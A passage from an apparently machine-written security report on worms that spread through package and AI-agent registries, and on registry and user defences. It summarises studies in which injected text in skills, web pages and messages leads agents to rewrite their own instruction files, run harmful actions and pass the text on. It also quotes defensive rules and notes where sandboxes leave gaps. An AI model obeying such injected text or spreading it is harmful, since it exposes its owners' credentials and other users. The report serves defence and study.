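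In an infinite network of the kind Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied, the average squared number of links per member is infinite, so the epidemic threshold is zero. Real networks are finite, so their threshold is small but above zero. For 40,000 members with an average of six links each, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's formulas give a threshold of about 0.06, compared with 0.17 if every member has exactly six.

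When the threshold is low, an infection can persist while reaching only a small share of members. In a very large network with the same average of six links, a spreading rate of 0.1 would keep about 7% of members infected, and a rate of 0.05 only about 0.3%. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought this could explain the history of 814 real computer viruses between 1996 and 2000. Many vanished within two months, but the survivors typically lasted six to 14 months at low levels, even though antivirus updates were available within days or weeks.

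#### Protecting hubs

*Immunization of complex networks* compared ways of stopping an infection from spreading through a network. It simulated two networks, both with an average of six links per member and a spreading rate of 0.25. In the network with evenly distributed links, protecting about 38% of members at random ended the outbreak. In the network with hubs, random protection failed unless it covered nearly everyone, but protecting the best-connected 16% was enough.

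Protecting members of a network at random mostly covers those with few links and leaves the hubs unprotected. In the invented network above, protecting ten random agents raises the threshold from 0.077 to only 0.085, while protecting the ten hubs raises it to 0.69, because more than half of the other agents' links lead to a hub. Results were similar on a real map of 6,313 points on the internet, where protecting a random 25% of the points cut the infection level by less than half, but protecting a small number of the best-connected points ended the outbreak.

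Defenders need to know where the hubs are, and Pastor-Satorras and colleagues describe a method that works without a full map of the network. Defenders pick people at random, ask each to name one contact, and protect that contact. Hubs have many contacts, so people name them often. A similar method might work for skills, which rarely list their dependencies. A registry could check a random sample of skills and protect whatever they most often rely on.

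The dependency maps of npm and of skills showed that public registries are uneven too, and the transmission figures from *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggest how much targeting could help. Among assistants infected in the first half of the runs, the most prolific 20% caused 62% of transmissions. Screening every document those assistants wrote would have cut the average early reproduction number from 1.66 to roughly 0.6, compared with about 1.3 for screening a random 20%. The 0.6 figure relies on hindsight, since nobody can know in advance exactly which assistants will spread the most. But the three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run, so readership would have been a useful guide.

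#### Why popular publishers are not always hubs

In these models, an infection can cross a link in either direction, but links in a registry mostly run one way, from a publisher to its users. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues explain that in one-way networks some members can catch an infection without being able to start a large outbreak, while others can start one but are unlikely to catch it.

A worm spreads most through accounts that both install a lot and publish to many people. A user who installs hundreds of skills but publishes nothing can lose passwords to a worm but can't help it spread. A worm is also unlikely to reach a publisher who never installs strangers' work, though one with a million users is still dangerous if an attacker steals their login directly. Download counts measure how many people an account publishes to, but not how much it installs.

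### A reproduction number for registries

For a worm that spreads through a registry, it makes sense to count infected publishers, since other victims cannot pass it on. The reproduction number is then the product of three factors:

reproduction number = other publishers reached before removal × share with a usable credential × chance of success

The first factor is the number of other publishers who install an infected publisher's releases before the registry removes them. The second is the share of those publishers whose machines hold a credential the worm could publish with. The third is the chance that the worm runs on such a machine and publishes from it. Nobody appears to have measured all three for any registry, so the numbers in the next table are invented.

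| Invented case | Publishers reached | With a usable credential | Success | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra controls | 200 | 2% | 50% | 2 |
| Removal in half the time | 100 | 2% | 50% | 1 |
| Three-quarters fewer usable credentials | 200 | 0.5% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Both controls | 100 | 0.5% | 50% | 0.25 |

In the first case, ten infected publishers would lead to 10,240 in the tenth generation if the worm never ran short of new victims. Faster removal alone brings this worm exactly to the threshold. With both controls, the original ten would infect only three or four more before the outbreak ended. Because the factors multiply, two controls that each stop only some infections can together keep an outbreak small.

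The averages can hide a publisher that could spread a worm widely. Suppose in the last case one publisher in 100 reaches 10,000 others and the other 99 reach nobody. The average is still 100 and the reproduction number is still 0.25, but a worm that infects a large publisher will infect 25 more publishers. If large publishers also install more strangers' work than small ones do, the worm will reach them more often than a simple average suggests, and the formula would have to give them more weight.

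A reproduction number below 1 also does not limit the harm to users. If the first ten infected publishers have a million users between them, a worm that soon stops spreading to new publishers can still steal from many of those users before the registry removes it.

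## What registries can do to stop a worm

A registry can protect all its users at once, including those who never change a setting. npm has introduced many controls since September 2025, and worms have kept appearing, so there is now some evidence of how well each control works. Registries for skills, tool servers and models have a shorter record.

### npm's changes since September 2025

After the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, GitHub announced that npm would eventually accept releases in only three ways: from a developer's own computer with two-factor authentication, with a token that lasts seven days, or through trusted publishing. The table below lists the main changes since then, with dates from GitHub's announcements and npm's documentation.

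| Date | Change at npm | Link it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | New publishing tokens last seven days by default and 90 at most | Gaining authority to publish |
| December 2025 | npm cancels all "classic" tokens, an older long-lived type, and limits logins to two hours | Gaining authority to publish |
| May 2026 | Maintainers can require a person to approve each release | Gaining authority to publish |
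| June 2026 | High-impact accounts become read-only for 72 hours after certain changes | Gaining authority to publish |
| July 2026 | Version 12 blocks setup scripts by default | Running on the victim's machine |
| July 2026 | npm scans packages before anyone can install them | Reaching other people |
| End of July 2026 | Tokens that skip two-factor authentication can no longer change accounts | Gaining authority to publish |
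| September 2026 | New trusted-publishing set-ups require approval unless the maintainer opts out | Gaining authority to publish |
| October 2026 | New trusted-publishing set-ups expire after 48 hours if nobody has published with them | Gaining authority to publish |
| January 2027 (planned) | Tokens that skip two-factor authentication can no longer publish directly | Gaining authority to publish |

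Most of these changes target the second link.

### Stronger logins

Two-factor authentication requires a publisher to provide a second proof of identity, such as a security key, as well as a password. Malware that has copied a password usually can't supply the second proof. According to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025), npm also requires this proof to publish during a two-hour login session. A worm on a developer's laptop therefore can't publish just because the developer is logged in. New packages have this protection by default, but existing packages kept their old settings.

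Automated releases are harder to protect because nobody is present to complete two-factor authentication, so many pipelines use tokens that bypass it. GitHub announced in *Strengthening npm security* (2025) that new tokens would last seven days by default instead of 30, with a maximum of 90.

A seven-day limit on token lifetimes helps mainly by leaving fewer working tokens for worms to find. A developer who creates a new token for one release a month has a working token only about a quarter of the time. A pipeline that releases every day benefits much less, because it always needs a working token. The limit also does little against a worm that uses a token within minutes, as ChainDrop did.

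GitHub planned to cancel classic tokens on 19 November 2025, according to *npm security update* (2025), but did not do so until 9 December. Shai-Hulud 2.0 struck in between, on 24 November. It is not known how many of the tokens it stole were classic, so it is unclear whether the delay mattered.

A fake login page can capture a six-digit second-factor code as easily as a password, and attackers used phishing to take over the 18 popular packages on 8 September 2025. GitHub plans to replace these codes with FIDO, a standard for security keys and passkeys that work only on the genuine website. CISA also urged organisations to require phishing-resistant logins for all developers.

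The 72-hour freeze applies when someone changes the email address on a high-impact account or uses a recovery code to get into it. Because that person may have taken over the account, the freeze gives the real owner time to object. It would not slow a worm that uses an existing token without changing the account's details.

### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token. Each time an approved build pipeline runs, npm gives it a credential that expires within minutes. PyPI introduced the method in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025.

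GitHub has gradually made trusted publishing easier to adopt. In February 2026, it let maintainers set up trusted publishing for many packages at once (*npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available*, 2026). In April, CircleCI joined GitHub and GitLab as a supported build platform. GitHub said in *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) that trusted publishing then covered "a large majority of npm publishers". This seems to mean publishers whose build platform supports it, and far fewer may use it.

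Trusted publishing should also limit how many packages an attacker can reach through one theft, because a trusted pipeline can release only the packages whose owners have authorised it. That can still be many packages. TanStack's pipeline, for example, released infected versions of 42.

Anyone who controls the pipeline can still publish, as the TanStack and ChainDrop attacks showed. Attackers also did this on 1 June 2026, releasing a worm called Miasma in more than 30 Red Hat packages. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that npm's trusted publishing accepted the packages.

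Trusted publishing is worth having because stealing a token from a laptop is easier to automate than taking over a well-protected pipeline. But it makes the security of an npm package depend on the security of the project's GitHub account and build settings.

#### The flaw disclosed in October 2026

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in npm's version of trusted publishing that could have let an attacker release new versions of other people's packages without stealing a credential. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. Together, the packages had over 10 million total downloads and more than a million a month.

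That averages only several hundred downloads a month per package, far fewer than *keyv* has. An attack through the flaw would probably have started slowly, but a worm could spread faster after infecting just one user who publishes something more popular.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. GitHub announced a fix on 2 October, 118 days after the report. Bloom told Zorz that it had received no reply since 8 July, despite following up six times. It is not known whether anyone used the flaw in an attack.

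Under a new npm rule, a trusted-publishing set-up expires after 48 hours unless it has produced a successful release, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

### Approval by a person

Staged publishing holds each new release in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining it with trusted publishing, so that the pipeline can add a release to the queue but can't make it public. Someone who took over the pipeline would still need the maintainer's approval to publish a release.

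This control came out 11 days after the TanStack attack. It might have stopped the attack, because a maintainer would have had to approve each infected version, and no maintainer had requested a release.

Staged publishing was available when ChainDrop began, but most existing projects had to opt in. In August, InfoQ (2026) described staged and trusted publishing as "opt-in and unevenly adopted". GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced in September that new trusted publishing configurations would use staging by default. According to npm, older configurations kept their previous behaviour, so the projects that adopted trusted publishing earliest may still be releasing without approval.

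Approval also depends on the maintainer paying attention. The owner of a library that changes twice a year would probably notice an unexpected release. A company that publishes dozens of packages a day might approve them out of habit, and most of the packages ChainDrop infected came from companies like that.

### Signed records of origin

When a trusted pipeline on GitHub or GitLab builds a public package from a public repository, npm automatically attaches a signed record of origin, like the one on the infected *keyv* release. The record shows where the package came from, but not whether the code is safe or the maintainer wanted the release.

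Several outbreaks have shown this limit. *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026) describes the TanStack attack as the first documented npm attack with valid records of this kind. It also cites VentureBeat's count of 633 malicious versions that passed the check on 19 May, the day of the @antv wave. Woollacott put that wave at 639 versions, so nearly all of it may have carried valid records.

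The infected Red Hat packages had valid records too. In September 2026, the security company CloudSEK found another case in a campaign called GHAPPIER (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*).

A record of origin therefore doesn't break any of the three links by itself, but it becomes useful if an installer refuses releases that lack one. Suppose a project always publishes through its pipeline, and a new version arrives without a record. The most likely explanations are a mistake or a stolen token. This check would stop a worm that had stolen a token, but it would not have stopped the TanStack attack.

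npm does not automatically create records for packages from CircleCI or private repositories, so a missing record is not always suspicious. After an attack, though, investigators can use a valid record to identify which pipeline to examine.

InfoQ reports that many developers would prefer a signature from the author, but GitHub has declined for a decade to require one, because doing so might discourage contributors. An author's signature would show the author's approval, which a pipeline's record cannot. But the same malware that steals tokens could also steal the signing key if the author kept it on an infected laptop.

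### Scanning before release

Scanning can break the third link by catching a malicious release before anyone installs it. On 28 July 2026, GitHub announced in *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* that npm would scan new packages before releasing them. The scan would typically take about five minutes, after which npm would release the package, block it, or hold it for a person to review. Publishers may be able to appeal a block.

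ChainDrop began a week later, so the scanner evidently didn't stop it. It's also unclear whether every package went through the full check, because the first package infected by the worm appeared three minutes after the malicious *keyv* release, which is shorter than the typical hold. The scan may have been unusually fast, or the recorded times may be upload times. The first victim could also have been infected through *keyv*'s source code, which the attacker had altered half an hour earlier.

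npm also let through the long-known malware that came back in September and the infected Tensorlake release in October. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomed the new scans but pointed out that GitHub's existing technology was leaving hundreds of malicious packages online each day.

These cases show only the scanner's failures. A worm that npm blocked at its first release might never make the news. GitHub's announcement gave no detection rate, so the scanner could be stopping most attempts or very few.

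#### Scanning skills

ClawHub also audits every release. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub's audit page combines results from VirusTotal, Tencent's A.I.G scanner, SkillSpector and a separate risk analysis. ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, reviews a skill's instructions, files and declared permissions. OpenClaw says that when a skill has a powerful ability, ClawScan checks whether the skill discloses it and needs it for its stated purpose, rather than assuming the ability is malicious.

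A weather skill has no reason to ask for a publishing token, so such a request would stand out. A skill that helps developers release packages does need one, so a malicious version would be harder to tell from a legitimate one.

ClawScan bases part of its review on a list of ten risks for AI agents from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance. The list was released in December 2025 with input from more than 100 experts. One entry covers agents' supply chains. Badlani and Bansal stress its point that agents can find and load new components while running, so a list of approved components may be out of date by the time the agent starts work. A registry that reviews each skill separately may also miss what an agent adds later.

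OpenClaw's *Security Audits* warns that an audit is "not a guarantee that a release is risk-free". Scanners miss some malicious skills, especially when their content changes after review.

Directories of tool servers seem to vary widely in whether they review submissions. In April 2026, OX Security submitted a test entry to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review, according to Badlani and Bansal. The test measured whether someone could get listed, and Badlani and Bansal do not report how many people would have installed the entry.

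### Waiting periods

An installation program can weaken the third link by ignoring new releases until they reach a certain age, which gives researchers and registries time to find malware. Dependabot waits three days. According to Stéphane Robert's blog, pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, has enforced a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026. npm added the option in February but left it off by default.

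A 24-hour wait before installing new releases would have protected users from the malicious *keyv* release, which npm replaced after 100 minutes. The same wait would probably block most malware on PyPI, since PyPI removes the vast majority of it within hours, according to *pip v26.1 adds support for “Relative Dependency Cooldowns”*. The post welcomes a version of pip, the standard Python package installer, that lets users set a waiting period once and leave it on.

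A wait also slows every later generation of a worm. ChainDrop spread from *keyv* to its next package in three minutes. If all installation programs waited a day, ten generations would take at least ten days instead of perhaps half an hour, and defenders could remove infected packages between generations.

The wait can help even if some publishers don't use it. A worm with a reproduction number of 2 would shrink if more than half of the publishers it would otherwise reach waited long enough to avoid it. This assumes that the publishers who wait are typical. If the busiest ones turn the wait off to get new features quickly, a larger share of the rest would have to use it.

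A waiting period can help even if nobody installs a release until it ends, because security companies examine many new releases automatically. But some malicious releases are discovered only after somebody installs them, and a stealthy worm could still be unknown when the waiting period ends.

Default settings may matter more as agents install more of the software. Bloom, which sells security products, estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). The figures come from a few dozen organisations, but if they are roughly right, few users can be checking the age of each package themselves.

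#### Protecting old releases

Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old. Without this rule, someone with a stolen token could add a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for years, which would expose even users who avoid new versions for safety.

PyPI's rule against adding files to a release after 14 days seems to disrupt few projects. *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (PyPI, 2026) reports that, of 15,000 popular packages checked, only 56 (0.4%) had added a file supporting Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. Those projects can publish a new version instead.

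### Removal and notice

Removing an infected release stops people from downloading it but doesn't clean the computers that already have it. Removal can also come too late to contain the worm. npm began removing ChainDrop's packages 22 minutes after the first public warning, which was fast by most standards, but the worm had already reached other publishers.

Registries can block uploads that contain known malware, as npm did during the first Shai-Hulud outbreak. This works best when every copy is the same, but the worm's source code became public in May 2026, and anyone has been able to make a modified version since then.

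Suspending an infected account would work even if the worm's copies differed. If npm had suspended the account after ChainDrop infected the first ServiceTitan package, it might have prevented most of the other 140 infections there. When GitHub announced the July scans, it said that it may act against a maintainer's account, depending on how serious and certain a finding is. This caution is understandable, because a false alarm could lock out a maintainer who urgently needs to release a fix.

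Cancelling stolen credentials can stop a worm without removing any packages. GitHub lets people who find leaked GitHub tokens report them for cancellation, and it extended the service to more types of token in March 2026. This would have been useful during Shai-Hulud 2.0, which left stolen data in public repositories. But mass cancellation could also set off malware like Tensorlake's, which deleted files when a victim cancelled a token.

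People who have already installed the malware need a warning, but the registry often doesn't know who they are because anyone can download a public package without an account. npm's check for known problems and the warnings on Hugging Face's model pages help only users who run the check or visit the page.

It can also be unclear who is responsible for dealing with a flawed skill. OpenClaw's *Security* asks people who find a flaw in somebody else's skill to contact its publisher or source repository. That makes sense for an honest mistake, but if a worm has taken over the publisher's account, the report may go to someone who no longer controls the skill.

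### Controls at each registry

The next table shows which controls each registry had in autumn 2026, with dates where known. "Not checked" means the registry may or may not have the control.

| Registry | Who can publish, and how | Checks on a release | Before and after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | Two-factor authentication by default for new packages (December 2025); trusted publishing (July 2025); approval by a person (May 2026) | Scan before release (July 2026); origin records for some packages | Optional waiting period (February 2026); removal of malware |
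| PyPI | Compulsory two-factor authentication (January 2024); trusted publishing (April 2023) | Signed origin records; scanning not checked | Optional waiting period in pip 26.1; no new files after 14 days (July 2026); removal of malware |
| ClawHub | Anyone with a GitHub account (June 2026) | Audit of each release; no signatures (June 2026) | Removal of malicious skills; waiting period not checked |
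| skills.sh | Not checked | Not checked | Removal of the skills that Zenity reported (August 2026) |
| Official MCP Registry | Not checked | Local servers go through the checks of npm or another package registry | Published entries cannot change; users report malware to the package registry |
| Hugging Face | Not checked | Scans of Pickle files, with the results on the model's page | Removal of malicious models; exact versions recommended but not required |

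Stéphane Robert's blog is the source for PyPI's two-factor authentication date and npm's waiting period. Most of the other entries come from the registries or from the investigations described earlier.

Many tool servers are npm packages and get the protections npm has built up over 15 years, such as two-factor authentication, signatures and trusted publishing. ClawHub was also already auditing skills by July 2026, so Badlani and Bansal overstated the gap when they wrote that month that the agent ecosystem had none of npm's controls.

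Their criticism is fairer for skills that never pass through npm. ClawHub's known controls mostly try to recognise harmful content, which is hard to do reliably. npm's approval step works even when nobody recognises the malware, because the worm can't supply a maintainer's second factor. ClawHub could require the same approval for updates to its most popular skills, or for accounts that publish hundreds of skills.

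### Costs

Each control slows someone's work. A waiting period can leave users with a known security flaw for longer, so an exception for urgent fixes is important. InfoQ expected npm's block on setup scripts to break builds whose owners had never checked which scripts they needed. Scanning adds 5 to 15 minutes to each release, which matters most when a maintainer is trying to replace an infected version.

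Volunteers do much of this extra work, which includes renewing tokens, approving releases and explaining false alarms. Since July, npm has been introducing a rule for legitimate packages that resemble malware, such as security-testing tools. Their maintainers have to declare the resemblance, describe the package's purpose in a separate file and publish the package with two-factor authentication.

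The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, recommends publishing by hand for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers. It acknowledges that manual publishing can slow larger teams, while automated pipelines are more convenient but add risk. So a single rule for all packages would suit some projects badly.

Registries are short of people too. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI has one full-time safety employee, who handles malware reports with a handful of volunteers. PyPI received 3.9 million new files in 2025, or about 10,700 a day. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of those files, the team would have to review more than 100 harmless files every day.

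Trusted publishing also gives a few companies more power. npm supports it only on machines hosted by GitHub, GitLab and CircleCI. Unless npm changes this, developers who run their own build servers will have to approve every automated release by hand from January 2027. Microsoft owns GitHub, which owns npm, so one company sets the registry's rules and runs one of the three build platforms that most easily satisfy them.

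Robert warns that relying on so few platforms concentrates risk. The October flaw, for example, exposed projects whose maintainers had followed GitHub's advice to adopt trusted publishing.

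## What the installing user or organisation can do

Registries can reduce the number of malicious items that reach users, but the effect of those that get through depends on how each user has set up the agent and its machine. Some protections are written advice to the language model, while others are limits that ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output. Tests on OpenClaw showed a large difference in effectiveness between the two.

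### Tests of three defences

*AgentWorm* repeated its attacks with three kinds of defence in place, running 180 new trials for each. It used every model from its earlier trials except Nemotron. Without a defence, the attacks had succeeded against these four models 65% of the time.

#### Written safety rules

The researchers tested three increasingly strict sets of safety rules, drawn from rules that OpenClaw users had already published. The mildest told the agent to treat links with suspicion and to ask when in doubt. The second added that the agent should treat web pages and other people's messages as data, never as instructions. The strictest also told the agent never to change its own files in response to a request in a message, web page or skill.

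| Rules in the agent's files | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| General caution | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Plus "outside content is data" | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| Plus "never change your own files" | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

Half of the attacks through skills succeeded even under the strictest rules. The rise from 65% to 75% in the skill column may be due to chance, because each of those figures comes from only 60 trials.

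The rules failed so often because they reach the model as text, just as the attack does. In most of the failures, the model read the safety rule and the malicious text in the same file, gave them equal authority and followed the malicious text. This doesn't explain why the agent saved that text in the first place, but at every stage a written rule works only if the model applies it. A brief warning stopped nearly all infections in the *Mind Viruses* experiments, though, so the benefit seems to vary a lot with the model and the attack.

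#### Blocking shell commands

OpenClaw can restrict an agent to a list of approved shell commands or remove its shell access altogether. Both measures blocked all the harmful actions in the study, where the list contained only a few harmless commands for reading files.

| Defence | Saved the text in AGENTS.md | Carried out the harmful action | Passed the text on | Completed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
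| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Shell restricted or blocked | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| All tools in a sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zero in the last column of the middle row is misleading. No attack counted as a success because the harmful action never ran, but the agents still saved the text and sent it to others almost as often as before. OpenClaw writes files with a separate tool, which a limit on the shell doesn't affect. The researchers call such agents asymptomatic carriers. Their owners would see nothing wrong, and an attacker who later found a harmful action that needed no shell could use all of them.

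*AgentWorm* also describes one of its three harmful actions inconsistently. It first says the action needs no shell, but later counts it among the shell commands that the restriction blocked. The finding that no harmful actions succeeded under the restriction may therefore depend on which tool the agent used.

#### Running every tool in a sandbox

The sandbox ran all the agent's tools, including the one that writes files, in a container that OpenClaw discarded at the end of the session. An agent could still obey the malicious text, but it changed only a temporary copy of AGENTS.md. When the agent restarted, it read the clean original. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so the researchers treat it as a guarantee. They ran the trials mainly to check that the sandbox worked as designed.

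The guarantee covers only text that the agent sends after a restart, because they counted nothing else as passed on. The result of zero is therefore little evidence of whether a sandboxed agent would repeat a malicious message within the same conversation. They also acknowledge that a flaw in the sandbox could let an attack escape.

### What a sandbox leaves outside

A user who turns on OpenClaw's sandbox can lose much of this protection through other settings. OpenClaw calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary". By default, sandboxed tools work in a separate folder, but users can give them write access to the agent's real workspace, which contains AGENTS.md. One mode sandboxes group chats but not the agent's main session, so a malicious skill that the owner uses there would run with full access. AgentWorm describes the changes as disappearing with each session, but OpenClaw's *Configuration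 — agent sandboxing* lists one container per agent as the default. Users can choose one container per session instead.

OpenClaw's gateway, the central program that connects the agent to its chat channels, always runs outside the sandbox. The infected MemTensor plugin started its malware when the gateway started, so sandboxing the agent's tools would probably not have contained the malware. An organisation could confine the gateway too by running all of OpenClaw in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files.

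Claude Code's sandbox covers less, applying only to shell commands and the programs they start, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. If Claude installs an infected npm package through the shell, the package's setup script runs inside the sandbox. Hooks and local tool servers run outside it with the user's full access, so the sandbox would not confine malware that started from an infected tool server or from an altered hook, as ChainDrop's malware was meant to.

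Sandboxed agents may also share files. Docker's agent sandboxes, for example, share a store of skills that is read-only by default. If a user gives one sandbox write access, its agent can alter skills that the others load. Keeping the store read-only prevents a worm in one agent from spreading to the others through the store.

#### The work a sandbox blocks

OpenClaw's sandbox has no network access by default, so an agent inside it can't install packages or call an online service. The standard container also lacks Node, the program that runs most JavaScript tools. A user who needs network access or Node has to build a different container or loosen the settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

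A sandbox hinders some agents more than others. An agent that summarises documents in one folder may work normally inside one, while an agent that builds software needs packages, test servers and a network connection. People who use agents to build software therefore have the most reason to switch the sandbox off, even though they also need it most, because their agents are more likely to run beside a publishing credential.

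### How many people use the sandbox

*AgentWorm* examined every OpenClaw configuration file that a GitHub search turned up on 27 April 2026. The search found 104 files in 88 repositories, and 82 remained after duplicates and unreadable files were removed. None of the 82 turned on the sandbox, three restricted shell commands, and 51 (62%) required a login from anyone who connected to the agent. A login keeps strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but it doesn't stop a worm whose text arrives through a conversation or skill that the agent already accepts.

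Only 14 of the 104 files were active deployments. Another 36 were backups of settings that somebody had once used, and 49 were templates for others to copy. Even if the 14 were a random sample, up to 23% of all deployments could have the sandbox on without any appearing among them. The corresponding limit for the 36 backups is 9.7%.

The files were also not a random sample, because companies rarely publish their security settings. A user who ran OpenClaw in a virtual machine would have been well isolated, but the configuration file might not show this.

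The researchers may even have searched for the wrong setting. They looked for *tools.sandbox*, but according to OpenClaw's documentation, users turn the sandbox on through *agents.defaults.sandbox*. If that was already the case in April, the survey could have missed some sandboxed agents. The survey suggests that sandboxing is rare among people who publish their settings, but it provides almost no evidence about private companies.

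The paper also examines 393 published templates for SOUL.md, OpenClaw's personality file. Fewer than half (177) contained any security rule, usually one about privacy. The paper says in one place that no template protected the agent's own configuration files and in another that fewer than five did. Either way, almost nobody who copied a template received the strictest rules tested in the experiment.

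#### Whether the defaults have changed

The researchers urged OpenClaw to turn the sandbox on by default, but it had not done so by September 2026. TechSpot reported that sandboxing was still off when version 2.0 came out in August. The release did show users where a plugin came from before they installed it, and it added one-time approvals that expire if an automated task starts behaving differently.

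Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the new version blocks any installation that would expose the agent to a network without requiring a login. This change tightened the one protection that most users in the survey already had. Claude Code's sandbox was also off by default in December 2026.

### Fixed versions and lockfiles

A project that installed the newest version of *keyv* from npm on the morning of 4 August 2026 could have received the infected version 6.0.0. Specifying the previous version by its exact number would have prevented this, but the packages that *keyv* depends on could still have changed. A lockfile prevents those changes too by recording the exact version of every package in the project, including transitive dependencies, usually with a fingerprint of each package's contents. An installer that follows the lockfile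 ignores newer releases and rejects any file that doesn't match its recorded fingerprint.

A lockfile stops a project from automatically picking up what a worm's victim publishes. However many infected versions the worm releases, none reaches the project until somebody updates the lockfile. Security fixes don't arrive automatically either, and anyone who updates the lockfile during an outbreak may record an infected version. A waiting period before each update reduces the risk of infection.

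Skills have no equivalent in common use. Jia and colleagues recommend that skill developers record the exact version, source repository and path of everything a skill reuses. That would also protect the skills that now install *axios* without naming a version. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, can write a lockfile for skills. It worked out compatible versions for 1,000 artificial skills in a median of 27 milliseconds, so computing time is no obstacle.

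A lockfile for skills also has to cover the packages they install. No study has measured how many infections lockfiles prevent, for skills or for npm packages in these outbreaks. The case for them is based on how they work and how briefly most infected releases were available.

### A bill of materials for skills

A bill of materials is an inventory of what a piece of software contains or needs. Ordinary ones list only packages, which is not enough for an agent that also depends on skills and outside services.

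Jia and colleagues found a public skill, *aegis-research-lab*, that still referred to the malicious tool server *postmark-mcp*. Other skills in the same repository depend on *aegis-research-lab*, so they lead to the server without naming it. If a company had installed one of these dependent skills, searching the skill's own file for "postmark-mcp" would find nothing, but an inventory that traced dependencies from skill to skill and then to the service would find it.

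Such cases may be common. The researchers searched for six kinds of suspicious content, such as exposed passwords and commands that fetch and run remote code. For each kind, 60% to 78% of the affected skills had it only through another skill. The search matched text patterns, so many matches may be harmless.

The researchers found that their tool builds these inventories fairly accurately, but they did not test whether having one helps an organisation respond faster. An inventory does not break any of the links by itself, but it can help people find and clean infected machines sooner, which would leave a worm less time to use each one.

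### Checks on what a skill may do

An install-time capability check compares what a skill declares it needs with what its files appear able to do. For example, an invoice-formatting skill might declare that it only reads files, while its script also sends data to a web address. The check would report the mismatch before the agent used the skill, which would stop the malicious skill from running.

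Bhardwaj built such a check into SkillFortify and proved that, within a simplified model, a skill that passes cannot exceed the access it declared. The proof covers only the commands and code that the tool can extract from the files, not what a language model might do after reading the skill's instructions, which is the route AgentWorm used. Many skills also make no declaration, because OpenClaw does not require one.

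In a test on 540 artificial skills, SkillFortify caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones (93%) and raised no false alarms. That result comes from a search for known patterns, so it doesn't show how well the capability check works. SkillFortify caught 84% of malicious tool-server configurations, four of the eight skills with names that imitated real ones, and none of the eight that exploited confusion between public and private package names. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the harmless skills were also unusually easy to clear, because real ones often run programs and use the network for legitimate reasons.

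Hermes Agent scans skills at install time using more than 65 rules. The scanner blocked the original AgentWorm skills every time, but all of them passed after the researchers adapted them. Install-time checks therefore seem useful against attackers who reuse known material, but much weaker against those who prepare for a particular scanner.

### Keeping publishing credentials elsewhere

An organisation can stop a worm from getting publishing credentials by keeping them off every machine where an agent runs. For example, developers and their agents could write and test code on machines that hold no login for npm, PyPI, ClawHub or Hugging Face. A separate pipeline would release the finished work after a person approved it. A worm that infected a developer's machine could still steal files there, but it would find no publishing credentials.

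GitHub logins need the same treatment, because ChainDrop could use them to alter its victims' repositories. An agent that has to save its code to GitHub can have access to only one project instead of every project its owner can change.

No experiment has measured how much this separation slows a worm. It should reduce the reproduction number in proportion to the share of publishers who adopt it, if those publishers are typical. Attackers then target the pipeline instead, as in the TanStack attack, which is why the approval step matters. Shai-Hulud 2.0 tried to delete the user's files when it found no credentials to spread with, so these machines need backups that the agent cannot reach.

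A sandbox can provide some of this protection. By default, OpenClaw's sandbox blocks access to several folders where programs usually store credentials, including npm's, and its commands don't inherit secrets from the host. Claude Code's sandbox is more permissive. Anthropic states that, by default, sandboxed commands can read credential files on most of the machine and inherit any secrets available to Claude Code. These commands have no direct internet access, and the list of approved web addresses starts empty. But approving npm's address so that the agent can install packages may also let it publish packages, so removing the token is still safer.

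OpenClaw 2.0 also hides credentials from the chat history and the language model. This makes it harder for malicious text to trick the agent into revealing a password, but it would not stop malware that reads the credential file directly.

### Protecting instruction files

AgentWorm's text survived restarts because the agent could edit AGENTS.md. If a person has to approve each change to that file, malicious text can still influence the current conversation, but it can't carry over into every later one without approval. If a team shares the file through a repository, this also stops the agent from publishing instructions on its own to everyone who copies the file.

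The approval has to come from software outside the model. According to Anthropic, Claude Code itself enforces permission rules, while written instructions only influence what the model tries to do. Claude Code gives extra protection to certain folders, including `.git`, but skips the prompts even for these if the user turns on bypass mode. Rules that forbid an action outright are stronger because, according to Anthropic, they apply in every mode. Teams should check that their rules protect instruction files and hooks, including from changes made through shell commands.

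There is no published test of human approval against a self-copying instruction. The closest evidence comes from Zha and Wang, who designed a broader defence called RTW-A. It has four parts:

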